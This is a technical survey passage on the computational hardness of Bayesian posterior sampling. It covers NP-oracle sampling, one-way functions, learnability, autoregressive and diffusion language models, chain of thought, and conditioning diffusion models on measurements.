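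According to *Polynomial time samplable distributions*, computing the probabilities of samplable distributions is exactly as hard as computing #P functions. Other distributions are easy to evaluate but hard to sample, like the one that puts all its weight on the solution of a sudoku. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* presents distributions that an agent can efficiently learn to evaluate but not to sample.

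### Posterior sampling with an NP oracle

An NP oracle would solve the coin problem by checking, in one query, whether any seed produces y. It is also enough to sample the posterior of any samplable prior.

A sampler is an ordinary program that reads n random bits. Suppose it prints a hypothesis and some evidence, and the agent observes the evidence e. Let W be the set of n-bit inputs on which the program prints e. These inputs were equally probable before the observation, so they still are. The agent can therefore sample the posterior by choosing a member of W uniformly at random and running the program on it to get the hypothesis. Since running the program also checks whether an input belongs to W, choosing this member amounts to choosing a random solution of an NP problem.

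The oracle can find a solution, but always taking the one it finds would ignore all the others. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 how to choose almost uniformly with an NP oracle. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, made the choice exactly uniform. Their method, which builds on ideas of Michael Sipser and Larry Stockmeyer, relies on *hash functions*, which assign short, random-looking labels to long strings. In outline it works like this:

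1. If W has at most 2n² members, use the oracle to list them all and choose one at random.
2. Otherwise, pick a random hash function that gives each input an m-bit label. Start with short labels and lengthen them until no label belongs to 2n² or more members of W.
3. Choose a label at random and list the members of W that have it.
4. Choose a random number j from 1 to 2n². Output the jth member on the list, or start again if the list is too short.

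Every step uses only NP questions. For instance, whether the labels are still too short is an NP question, because a list of 2n² members with the same label proves that they are. The oracle can also supply a short list one bit at a time, by answering questions such as "is the third bit of the fifth member a 0?"

The last step makes the choice uniform. Lists differ in length, so choosing at random from whichever list came up would favor members on short lists. By drawing j from the same range every time, the agent gives each member of W the same probability, 2^-m / (2n²). Bellare and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, every list has at least n²/2 members. Each attempt then succeeds with probability at least 1/4, so the chance of 20 failures in a row is below 1%.

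The formula with 300 coins has about 10^32 solutions, and the limit of 2n² is 180,000. Labels of 89 bits divide the solutions into about 6 × 10^26 lists of roughly 160,000 each, which is short enough to write out.

The lengths of the lists also give an estimate of the number of solutions, because 160,000 × 2^89 is about 10^32. Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that an agent with randomness and an NP oracle can approximate such counts to within any fixed percentage. A posterior probability is a ratio of two counts, so the agent can approximate it too. The agent probably can't compute posteriors exactly, because Toda's theorem implies that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level if randomness and an NP oracle were enough to do so.

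The procedure shows that approximate inference is no harder than NP, whereas exact inference is #P-hard. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* adapts the method of Bellare and colleagues to run on real computers, and reports samples more evenly distributed than those of the best competing program that could handle problems of similar size.

### Postselection

*Postselection* is the power to run a program and keep only the runs with a chosen outcome, however rare, without counting the time spent on the others. *Computational Complexity of Some Quantum Theories in 1+1 Dimensions* (2015) describes it as "free retries". It amounts to rejection sampling with no time spent on rejected draws, so it shows what an agent could do if conditioning took no extra time.

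An agent with this power could solve any NP problem. As *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* explains, the agent would guess a solution at random and postselect on the guess being correct. If there might be no solution, the agent can postselect on "the guess is correct or y is heads", where y is the biased coin from the argument for Dagum and Luby's theorem.

For ordinary randomized programs, postselection gives no more power than randomness with an NP oracle. A postselected program is a samplable prior conditioned on an event, and the hashing procedure can sample from the resulting conditional distribution. BPP_path, the class of problems that postselected programs solve, therefore lies within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

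Quantum programs gain more from postselection. Aaronson proved in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* that quantum polynomial time with postselection equals PP. The hashing argument fails because a quantum computer has no hidden string of random bits for the agent to recover. Its probabilities come from squaring *amplitudes*, numbers that can be negative and cancel. If S of the 2^n candidates are solutions, a postselected quantum program can produce an amplitude proportional to 2^n − 2S. It can then test whether this amplitude is negative, which it is exactly when more than half of the candidates are solutions.

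An NP oracle may not be enough to condition a prior that only a quantum computer can sample. If it were always enough, PP would lie within the polynomial hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse. *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage, or, Towards Cryptography from #P-Hardness* (2024) uses this kind of difficulty, the hardness of approximating the probabilities of quantum samples, to build a quantum substitute for one-way functions.

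### If one-way functions do not exist

The coin example shows that if one-way functions exist, some samplable prior is hard to condition on typical evidence. Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient agent can condition every samplable prior on most of the evidence that the prior produces.

The key step is a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, which *Average-Case Complexity* describes. An inverter for a function f only has to find some input that produces the output y. An agent that wants to sample a posterior needs a random such input, because an inverter that always returned the same one would make one explanation look certain when there may be many. Impagliazzo and Luby showed that if no function is one-way, then for most outputs y an efficient program can choose nearly uniformly among the inputs that produce y. Hashing helps here too, because the program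 can use an inverter for a function that outputs both f(x) and a hash label of x, and give it y with a random label.

If f is the part of a sampler that prints the evidence, this program samples the posterior. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the equivalence formally. One-way functions don't exist if and only if every efficient sampler can be approximately inverted. This means that for any polynomial p, an efficient program can take the sampler's output and generate random bits that could have produced it, so that the joint distribution of bits and output differs from the real one by at most 1/p(n). Cryptographers use the equivalence in both directions. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) shows that a certain kind of quantum cryptography requires one-way functions, by proving that an agent able to sample posteriors could break it.

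So far the agent has needed to know the sampler. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin claimed that if one-way functions don't exist, a single efficient algorithm can predict data from any unknown samplable source. They called this *universal extrapolation* but left out the proofs. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) supplied the proofs in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* and showed that efficient learning of this kind is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

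A time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior, Q^t, gives a string the probability that a universal machine prints it within t steps when its program consists of random bits. If a d-bit program samples the source quickly enough, Q^t gives every string at least about 2^-d times the probability that the source gives it. Solomonoff's convergence proof then still works. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program can also approximate the predictions of Q^t.

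Suppose d is 100 and the factor is exactly 2^-100. Ignoring the error in approximating Q^t, about 35,000 observations are enough to guarantee that, with probability at least 90%, the predictor's probability for every event at a randomly chosen step is within 0.1 of the true one. This number grows in proportion to d.

The learner's running time grows exponentially with the *computational depth* of the information behind the source. A string has depth k if roughly a fraction 2^-k of the random programs that print it do so within t steps. Efficient samplers almost never produce deep strings, so the learner is fast on typical sources, but not on every source.

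Nobody has ruled out a world in which typical NP problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist. Impagliazzo named it Pessiland, because it would have neither fast algorithms for NP nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima propose the name "Learnabilica" instead, since machine learning would be easy there.

Prediction is also closely linked to compression. In the coin example, a fast program of about 128 bits plus the length of G prints each generator string, while almost no random 256-bit string has a description much shorter than itself. Longer seeds and outputs can make this gap large for any fixed G. A program that measured the length of the shortest fast description could then tell generator strings from random ones. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if computing this length is hard on average for random strings.

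Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, extended the positive result to every source, including those with deep descriptions. If an unknown randomized program runs in t steps, their algorithm predicts its output in time polynomial in t. They assume that an efficient program can approximate the length of the shortest fast description of every string. This assumption is stronger than the absence of one-way functions but weaker than P = NP.

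In the same paper, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a family of polynomial-time predictors such that, if any efficient program can predict the next bits of a source to within a fixed error, some member of the family can too. The result is unconditional and holds whether or not one-way functions exist, because it compares the predictor only with other efficient predictors. The guarantee is therefore weak on generator strings, which no efficient predictor predicts well. The result covers only fixed error levels, the right member of the family depends on the source, and Hirahara and Nanashima concede that the method may be too slow to use.

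In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira place universal extrapolation at the top of a hierarchy of five learning tasks. They point out that these tasks are hard because the learner has to handle every efficient source. Narrower tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms even if cryptography is secure.

### Kosoy's search for a frugal universal prior

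Kosoy has been looking for what she calls a frugal universal prior. It should be broad enough to learn any pattern that a bounded agent could learn, and still allow Bayesian inference in polynomial time. The obvious candidate is Solomonoff's prior with a time limit, such as Q^t.

For a long time Kosoy thought this candidate could not work, partly because of pseudorandomness. The prior gives weight to both fair coin flips and the generator, so its exact posterior distinguishes them, which no polynomial-time agent can do. Removing the generator doesn't seem to help, because a prior that covers all short, fast programs will include some generator.

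Kosoy then noticed that this may be the only obstacle, since fast descriptions are easy to measure on average if one-way functions don't exist. She compared it to a game in which an agent must guess a password. No agent can be sure of guessing a random 128-bit password quickly, and nobody regards this as a failure of reasoning. A sensible standard allows a number of mistakes that grows exponentially with the length of the password. The seed of a generator is also random and has no structure, and predicting the generator's output requires finding the seed.

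Her proposal is to change the standard of success. *Regret* is the amount by which an agent falls short of what it could have achieved if it had known the truth. Kosoy conjectures that a polynomial-time agent can meet a useful bound on regret for a time-limited Solomonoff prior. The bound would treat two cases differently:

- If the seed is a fixed part of the hypothesis, it adds to the length of the description but not to its structure. The permitted regret then grows exponentially with the length of the seed. With 10 bits, the agent can try all 1,024 seeds and is expected to learn. With 128 bits, the bound allows it to fail for longer than it will ever run.
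- If the seed is random, sampling the sequence is easy but predicting it from its past is hard. With the right measure of complexity, one that counts the cost of prediction, the hypothesis is so complex that the bound demands almost nothing.

On this view, an agent that keeps answering 1/2 in the coin example has done nothing wrong, even though the posterior is far from 1/2. The proposal requires accuracy except where achieving it would mean breaking a cipher, so it doesn't make exact Bayesian inference feasible.

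The conjecture is unproven, and the evidence for it is indirect. Kosoy considers it a weakness that the link between one-way functions and short descriptions holds only on average. The unconditional predictors of Hirahara and Nanashima are encouraging, because they show that an efficient learner can match every other efficient learner in at least one setting. But they only predict bits, to within a fixed error, and don't give the kind of bound Kosoy wants. Her conjecture also relies on a theory, not yet developed, that would separate structure from noise for an agent with limited time.

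### Structure and noise for a bounded observer

Finzi and colleagues propose such a separation. They consider programs that can both sample a distribution and evaluate its probabilities within a time limit. For a source of data X, they choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + average of log2(1 / P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model P, and the second is the number needed to encode the data using P. At the minimum, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the source, which measures the structure a bounded observer can find, and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*, which measures the part that looks random to that observer.

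When the generator's seed is random, its 256-bit output contains at most 128 bits of randomness for an observer with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, an m-bit output has a time-bounded entropy of at least m − 2 bits, minus a negligible amount, and an epiplexity of at most a small constant. To that observer the output is almost all noise, with very little structure, as Kosoy's argument requires.

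Finzi and colleagues also show that sources with more structure exist if one-way functions do, but their proof guarantees very little structure. It shows that the epiplexity of some sources of m-bit strings grows at least in proportion to log m, and log2 m is only about 40 for a trillion bits of data. They say that this bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity of natural data, which they estimate by training neural networks.

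A fixed seed causes trouble for Kosoy's purpose. Suppose a 2,000-bit program stretches a particular 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can use the model "a random output of this generator", which takes 2,000 bits, and then use 128 bits of data to specify the seed, which counts as noise. A bounded observer can't use that model, because evaluating its probabilities would mean searching through the seeds. Its best option is to write most of the seed into the program. This takes about 2,128 bits in total, still far fewer than the million bits of output. Most of the seed then counts as structure, but Kosoy needs a measure that treats it as noise.

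## Language models that predict one token at a time

Large language models, like the models that Finzi and colleagues consider, are fast to sample and to evaluate. Most are *autoregressive*, which means that they produce a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and compute the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product

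P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × ... × P(xn | x1, ..., xn−1)

For example, if a text starts with "the" with probability 0.05, "cat" follows "the" with probability 0.01, and "sat" follows "the cat" with probability 0.1, then a text starts with "the cat sat" with probability 0.00005. To sample a text, a program draws the first token, then draws the second given the first, and so on. Conditioning on how a text begins is just as easy, because the program can start from that beginning.

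Every distribution over texts can be written as such a product, but a network can compute only some of them, because it has a limited number of parameters and does a limited amount of computation per token. In a *transformer*, the most common design, this computation grows in proportion to the length of the text so far.

### A formula followed by a solution

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) studied texts that consist of a formula followed by values that make it true. Such texts are easy to check. The formula "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)" has the solutions 010, 011, 101 and 111. If they are equally likely, the token after the formula should be 1 with probability 2/4. After a 1, the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the last token is certainly 1.

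With 300 coins, the correct probability that a 1 follows the formula is the fraction of solutions in which x1 is heads. This fraction is the posterior from the first coin example, so the model would have to do exact Bayesian inference in the time it takes to predict one token.

Even a rough estimate is hard, for the same reason as in Dagum and Luby's theorem. If the model's error were always below 1/2, picking the more likely value for each coin in turn would produce a solution whenever one exists.

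Lin and colleagues put no limit on training time or data, and they allow different parameters for each text length, as long as the number of parameters grows only polynomially. The trained parameters then play the same role as the string built into a P/poly circuit. Their theorems therefore assume that P/poly does not contain NP, which is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if P/poly did contain NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

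Under this assumption, Lin and colleagues prove that there are distributions for which a program can quickly compute the relative weight of any text, but which no efficient autoregressive model can represent. Some of these distributions also defeat weaker goals:

- No efficient autoregressive model gives positive probability to exactly the right set of texts.
- A model that gives every valid text positive probability, as standard output layers do, ranks some invalid text at least as high as some valid one.
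- No efficient model, even a randomized one, can approximate all the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor.

These worst-case results show that every model fails after some formulas, if the formulas can be long enough, but they don't show that it fails after typical ones. Lin and colleagues also leave open whether this problem arises for most sets of texts that are easy to check or only for special ones.

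### Energy, hidden tokens and lookup tables

Lin and colleagues compare three alternatives, each of which lacks something autoregressive models provide. An *energy-based model* gives each text a score, and the text's probability is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all texts. A *latent-variable model* generates hidden tokens before the visible ones. A *lookup model* stores the next-token probabilities for every possible beginning of a text.

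In the table, "hard" means hard for some models of that kind. The entries for conditioning follow from the formula example. The entries for the most likely text follow from *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026), which proves that finding this text is NP-hard even for autoregressive models.

| Model | Evaluate a text | Sample | Condition on a beginning | Find the likeliest text |
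|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Energy-based | Easy up to an unknown constant | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Latent-variable | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Lookup | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy if stored in advance |

The lookup model pays for its row of easy tasks with a table that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Hidden tokens help because the model can write the solution first. Suppose it flips 300 hidden coins and then prints a formula made only of clauses that the flips satisfy. Each clause is easy to choose, and the visible texts are exactly the formulas that have a solution. Sampling is fast, but deciding whether a given formula has positive probability means solving 3-SAT. Lin and colleagues prove that such models can produce any set of texts in NP. Hidden tokens that come after the visible ones add no power.

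The extra power of energy-based models has helped less in practice. In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, purely energy-based models predicted text worse than comparable autoregressive ones, perhaps because they are harder to train. Multiplying a trained autoregressive model's probabilities by a learned correction gave a small but statistically significant improvement with both network designs on all three text datasets.

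### What a transformer computes in one pass

Lin and colleagues' theorems cover every efficient next-token predictor. A single pass through a transformer appears to be able to compute much less than a polynomial-time algorithm can. For every position in the text, each layer computes a weighted average of information from other positions and then does a small calculation. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

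*TC0* is the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, built from "and", "or", "not" and majority gates with any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass, provided the number of digits in its calculations grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text. The proofs replace each layer with a small circuit, using majority gates to compute averages. The total depth is constant because the number of layers is fixed.

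TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers. It lies inside P, but nobody has proved that it is smaller than P, so it is also a conjecture that one pass cannot solve every problem in P. If the model's numbers have a fixed number of digits, one pass falls into a smaller class without majority gates, which is known to be smaller than P.

Tracking repeated rearrangements seems to need more depth. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave transformers lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements of five objects and asked for the combined result. The rearrangements came from a set of 60, so a random guess is right 1/60 of the time. They cite a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola to argue that, on long lists, no TC0 circuit does noticeably better than guessing. Their argument must rest on an unproved assumption, because the task is in P and an unconditional proof would show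 that TC0 is smaller than P.

Four-layer transformers trained to write down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased these notes before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers trained without notes did well only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Notes of this kind are called a *chain of thought*. On each pass, the model reads the tokens it has already written, so a chain of T tokens allows T passes in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, because the model can write the value of one gate per step and each value depends only on values already written.

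A transformer can also simulate a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, while those that write logarithmically many can solve only problems in TC0.

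*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that longer chains of thought solve more problems. For example, on inputs of n tokens, some problems can be solved with about n^1.1 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n. For an input of a million tokens, n^1.1 is only about four million.

Their proof starts from simulations in both directions. A chain of about t tokens can simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps, and a Turing machine can simulate a chain of t tokens in roughly t² steps. These simulations only separate chains of very different lengths, such as t and t^9. Le and colleagues extend the result to closer lengths by *padding* the inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same chain shorter relative to the input. If a slightly longer chain never helped, one could repeat this argument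 until a much longer chain didn't help either, which would contradict the first separation.

With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Finding a solution to the formula in the example is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, some formulas would still require a superpolynomially long chain.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought that open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote for two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. The models therefore rely on what they have written. However, nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems, and part of the loss comes from erasing the answer, which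 a finished chain often contains.

### Representing a pattern and learning it

All these theorems are about whether suitable parameters exist, not whether training can find them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out that a transformer may never learn to use intermediate steps well, even if it is capable of doing so.

Finite automata are easy to run but can be hard to learn from examples. An automaton reads a text one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, so a program can run it in linear time. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) considers a learner that sees example texts and is told, at each position, which symbols could come next. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can do even slightly better than guessing on all automata of polynomial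 size, even if it may use a neural network instead of an automaton. The result doesn't apply to easier families of patterns, or to a learner that sees the intermediate steps of a computation. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses such steps as training examples and gives learning guarantees for very simple next-token predictors that can still simulate general computation.

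### Why the order of writing matters

A program can easily generate texts such as "15,347 = 103 × 149", with a random pair of large primes on the right, by choosing the primes and multiplying them. An autoregressive model has to write the product first and then find its factors. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if factoring is hard on average, then for long enough numbers there is a set of texts whose probability under any efficient autoregressive model differs from its true probability by at least 0.99.

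The formula texts have the same asymmetry, since they are easy to generate backward, with the solution before the formula. A program can flip the 300 coins first and then pick each of the 1,000 clauses at random from those the coins satisfy. Every assignment satisfies the same number of possible clauses, so each valid pair of formula and solution is equally likely.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the factoring example to any one-way function f. Texts consisting of f(x) followed by x are hard to generate from left to right, but a model that can insert tokens anywhere can easily write x first and then put f(x) in front. Unlike Lin and colleagues' theorems, this paper's theorem covers models that can sample the next token but cannot compute its probability.

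Private memory would also solve the problem, since a model could choose the primes in secret before writing their product. Arnon and colleagues prove that a model with k bits of memory can be replaced by one without memory that is about 2^k times larger. Ten bits therefore reduce the required model size by a factor of about a thousand at most, but hundreds of bits can make an otherwise infeasible task feasible. An ordinary language model has no memory beyond the text, but it can get the same benefit by writing the primes in a hidden chain of thought.

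No fixed order works for the output of a pseudorandom generator. Yet Arnon and colleagues construct a generator whose output a model can produce by insertion. The model writes random bits that encode a seed, computes the rest of the output from them, and then inserts more random bits so that nobody can tell which bits encode the seed.

The order of tokens also matters for compression. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that efficient next-token models are equivalent, to within two bits per text, to efficient compression methods that keep the compressed texts in alphabetical order. If one-way functions exist, efficient compression without that condition can do much better. Suppose a text consists of 256 bits from a pseudorandom generator followed by the generator's 128-bit seed. A compressor can store only the seed and recompute the rest. An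 efficient next-token model has to predict the generator's output before it reaches the seed, and needs about 256 bits for that part alone.

### Conditioning on the end of a text

A distribution can be easy to generate from left to right but hard to complete from the middle or the end. Pachet and Roy prove this with a model that writes random values for a formula's variables. If the values satisfy the formula, the model ends the text. Otherwise it first adds one of two filler tokens with equal probability. Each next-token probability is easy to compute because the model only has to check whether the values satisfy the formula.

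For the three-coin formula, each of the four solutions has probability 1/8, and each of the eight texts with a filler token has probability 1/16. Any most likely text is therefore a solution whenever one exists, so finding a most likely text is NP-hard. A text ends right after the last coin exactly when the formula holds, which is the evidence in the first coin example. Computing the exact probability of such an ending is therefore #P-hard.

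This problem is a special case of filling a gap between a given beginning and ending, of writing exactly twelve syllables, and of ending on a particular word. But if the model has only a few possible states, as in a simple Markov chain, and a finite automaton can check the constraint, a program can track both states together and sample exactly.

Training another autoregressive model to generate the conditioned texts doesn't always work. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient autoregressive model and an easily checked constraint for which no efficient autoregressive model produces exactly the first model's texts that satisfy it.

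### Sampling under a constraint

A common shortcut is to block any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. This can badly distort the distribution. Suppose a model starts 90% of its texts with A and 10% with B. Only 1% of the texts that start with A satisfy the constraint, but all of those that start with B do. The correct posterior probability of A is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. Blocking tokens leaves the probability of A at 90%, because A can still lead to a valid text.

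*Sequential Monte Carlo* corrects this by extending many partial texts, or *particles*, at once. Each particle gets a weight equal to the probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens, and the program then copies particles in proportion to their weights. Of 1,000 particles, about 900 start with A and end up with weight 0.01, while 100 start with B and keep weight 1. A's share of the total weight is 9/109, again about 8%. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) links closer approximations of the posterior to better results on several benchmark tasks. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the estimate is biased when the number of particles is finite, but the bias disappears as the number grows.

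Rejection sampling is exact but would accept about 11% of the draws in this example. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds it up by ruling out beginnings that cannot lead to a valid text, without changing the distribution of accepted texts.

These methods work well when a partial text indicates whether the finished text is likely to meet the condition. In Pachet and Roy's example it doesn't, because the weights stay equal until the last coin. The methods then need about as many particles as rejection sampling needs draws.

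### Filling gaps in any order

A *masked diffusion language model* starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps. During training, the network learns to predict a random set of hidden tokens in each text. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) describes this training objective as equivalent to the autoregressive objective averaged over all possible orders.

Leaving an ending visible conditions such a model on it. But the posterior is no easier to compute, because the network now has to compute it. In one of the training patterns, the formula is visible and the solution is hidden. By the argument of Lin and colleagues, no polynomial-size network can predict correctly for every such pattern unless P/poly contains NP.

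A model that fills several positions at once makes another error, because it draws each token independently. If the correct texts are 00 and 11, each with probability 1/2, a model that fills both positions in one step produces 01 or 10 half the time. Filling one position at a time avoids this error but takes as many steps as autoregressive generation.

Independence makes one kind of conditioning easy. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives an algorithm that samples exactly from the model's independent predictions at a single step, under any constraint that a finite automaton can check. For autoregressive models, even conditioning on a fixed length is #P-hard. The algorithm's guarantee does not extend to the distribution that the diffusion model would produce by filling positions one at a time.

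Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from choosing the order in which it generates tokens. In *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025), Yang, Zhou and colleagues prove that this freedom doesn't let masked diffusion models solve any problem that autoregressive models can't, other things being equal. They find that models are more powerful if they can also insert, delete and re-mask tokens. The first result seems to conflict with the factoring example. Arnon and colleagues explain that Yang and colleagues let the autoregressive model write each token with its intended position and rearrange the text afterward, whereas the factoring example requires it to write the final text directly.

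The order in which a model predicts tokens matters a good deal in practice. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, trained a model to choose its own order while learning to predict tokens, and it outperformed several other diffusion models on language benchmarks. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) kept the network design and data the same and changed only the order of prediction. Masked diffusion did better than left-to-right prediction when training data were scarce. A plausible reason is that masked diffusion hides different tokens each time it trains on a text, so the model gets many different prediction tasks from that text instead of repeating the same one.

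## Diffusion models conditioned on a measurement

The diffusion models that generate images work with numbers instead of tokens. During training, a network receives images with varying amounts of random noise and learns to estimate the clean image. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

### Following the score

The *score* of a distribution at a point is the gradient of the logarithm of its density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. If x is an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, the score of the noisy images at x is

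(average clean image given x − x) / σ²

A network that estimates the clean image therefore also estimates the score. Suppose a single pixel is −1 or 1 with equal probability, σ is 1, and the noisy value is 2. The clean pixel is then 1 with probability 98%, so its average is 0.96. The score is 0.96 − 2 = −1.04, which points from the noisy value back toward 1.

The sampler repeatedly takes a small step guided by the score, adds a little fresh noise, and lowers the noise level. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that this takes polynomial time and tolerates errors in the score that are small on average. The sampler works even when the prior has many separate clusters, because it starts at the highest noise level, where the clusters merge.

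### Restoring a blurred photograph

Suppose a camera takes a blurred, grainy picture of a license plate. Each measured pixel is an average of neighboring pixels plus random noise, so

y = Ax + noise

where x is the sharp image, A is a table of numbers that describes the blur, and y is the measurement. Filling in missing parts of a picture and reconstructing an MRI scan have the same form. If 3 and 8 are equally common on plates, and a 3 would produce this blur with twice the probability of an 8, a posterior sampler should return a 3 two times out of three.

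By Bayes' rule, the posterior's score is the prior's score plus the gradient of log P(y | x). This gradient has a simple formula when x is a clean image. When x is noisy, however, P(y | x) is an average over every clean image that could have produced it, and the network gives only the mean of those images.

### A one-way function inside the prior

Gupta and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, there are priors whose scores a polynomial-size network can approximate at every noise level, but whose posteriors no polynomial-time algorithm can sample. This holds even if the algorithm is allowed to fail on 10% of measurements and to produce slightly inaccurate samples.

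One-way functions were already known to make some samplable priors hard to condition. Here, conditioning remains hard even when the algorithm also has the scores at all noise levels, which is much more than a sampler provides.

The obvious construction is a prior over pairs (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of bits and f is a one-way function. A measurement that shows only f(s) then forces a posterior sampler to find s. But at medium noise levels a noisy image could come from many different pairs, and it isn't clear that a small network can compute the score. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode f(s) in a way that noise erases:

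1. Draw the bits of s at random, each −1 or 1, and compute the bits of f(s).
2. For each bit of s, draw a number from a narrow bell curve around −1 or 1.
3. For each bit of f(s), draw a number from a wider bell curve and restrict it to a fine grid. If the bit is 1, the grid contains the multiples of some spacing. If it is −1, the grid is shifted by half that spacing.

With a spacing of 0.1, a 1 produces numbers such as 0.6 and 0.7, and a −1 produces numbers such as 0.65 and 0.75. The measurement gives the numbers from step 3 with an error much smaller than the spacing, so a reading of 0.71 almost certainly means 1. The posterior sampler has to supply the missing numbers from step 2, and their signs give an s that f maps to the observed bits.

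The scores are still easy to compute. If the wider bell curve has standard deviation 1, noise as large as the grid spacing leaves each grid within one part in a hundred million of a smooth bell curve. The numbers are then practically independent, and a network can handle them one at a time. With less noise, the network can read s from the signs of the first group, compute f(s), and tell which grids apply. These two cases cover every noise level because the values encoding 0 and 1 in s are much farther apart than the grid points.

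Rejection sampling works on every such problem, but slowly. For m measured numbers with error β, it takes roughly (c/β)^m draws, where c is a constant. If c is 1 and β is 0.05, ten measurements take about 10^13 draws and a hundred take about 10^130. Gupta and colleagues prove that posterior sampling takes time exponential in m, under the stronger assumption that inverting some one-way function on m bits also does. Rejection sampling is then close to optimal for their prior, apart from a factor in the exponent that grows like log log d, where d is the number of coordinates in the image.

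### One measurement can be enough

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove that a single measured number can make the posterior hard to sample. Their prior is a list of independent fair coins, each worth −1 or 1, and its scores are easy to compute. The measured number is a weighted sum of the coins, which equals zero. With weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, one solution is 8 + 7 − 6 − 5 − 4 = 0. Finding such signs for an arbitrary list of whole numbers is the NP-hard partition problem, so a polynomial-time posterior sampler would imply NP ⊆ BPP.

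This result relies on a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions, but it concerns only the worst choice of weights, whereas Gupta and colleagues' result covers typical measurements. The weights also have to be exponentially large, which amounts to an extremely precise measurement. With one measurement of moderate precision, rejection sampling takes polynomial time for most readings. Moitra and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could run in time polynomial in the size of the weights, though they consider it unlikely.

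### Guidance

Most practical methods add an approximate *guidance term* to the prior's score at each step. The best-known method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), treats the average clean image as if it were the true one.

DPS can get the guidance term wrong for the pixel that is −1 or 1. Suppose a measurement of the pixel reads 1 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and the sampler is at the noisy value 0 with σ = 1. The clean pixel could be either −1 or 1, and the correct guidance term is 1.0. DPS assumes that the pixel is exactly 0 and gets 4.0. At the noisy value 1, the correct term is 0.24 and DPS gets 0.40. Users can multiply the DPS term by a weight, but no single weight corrects both errors.

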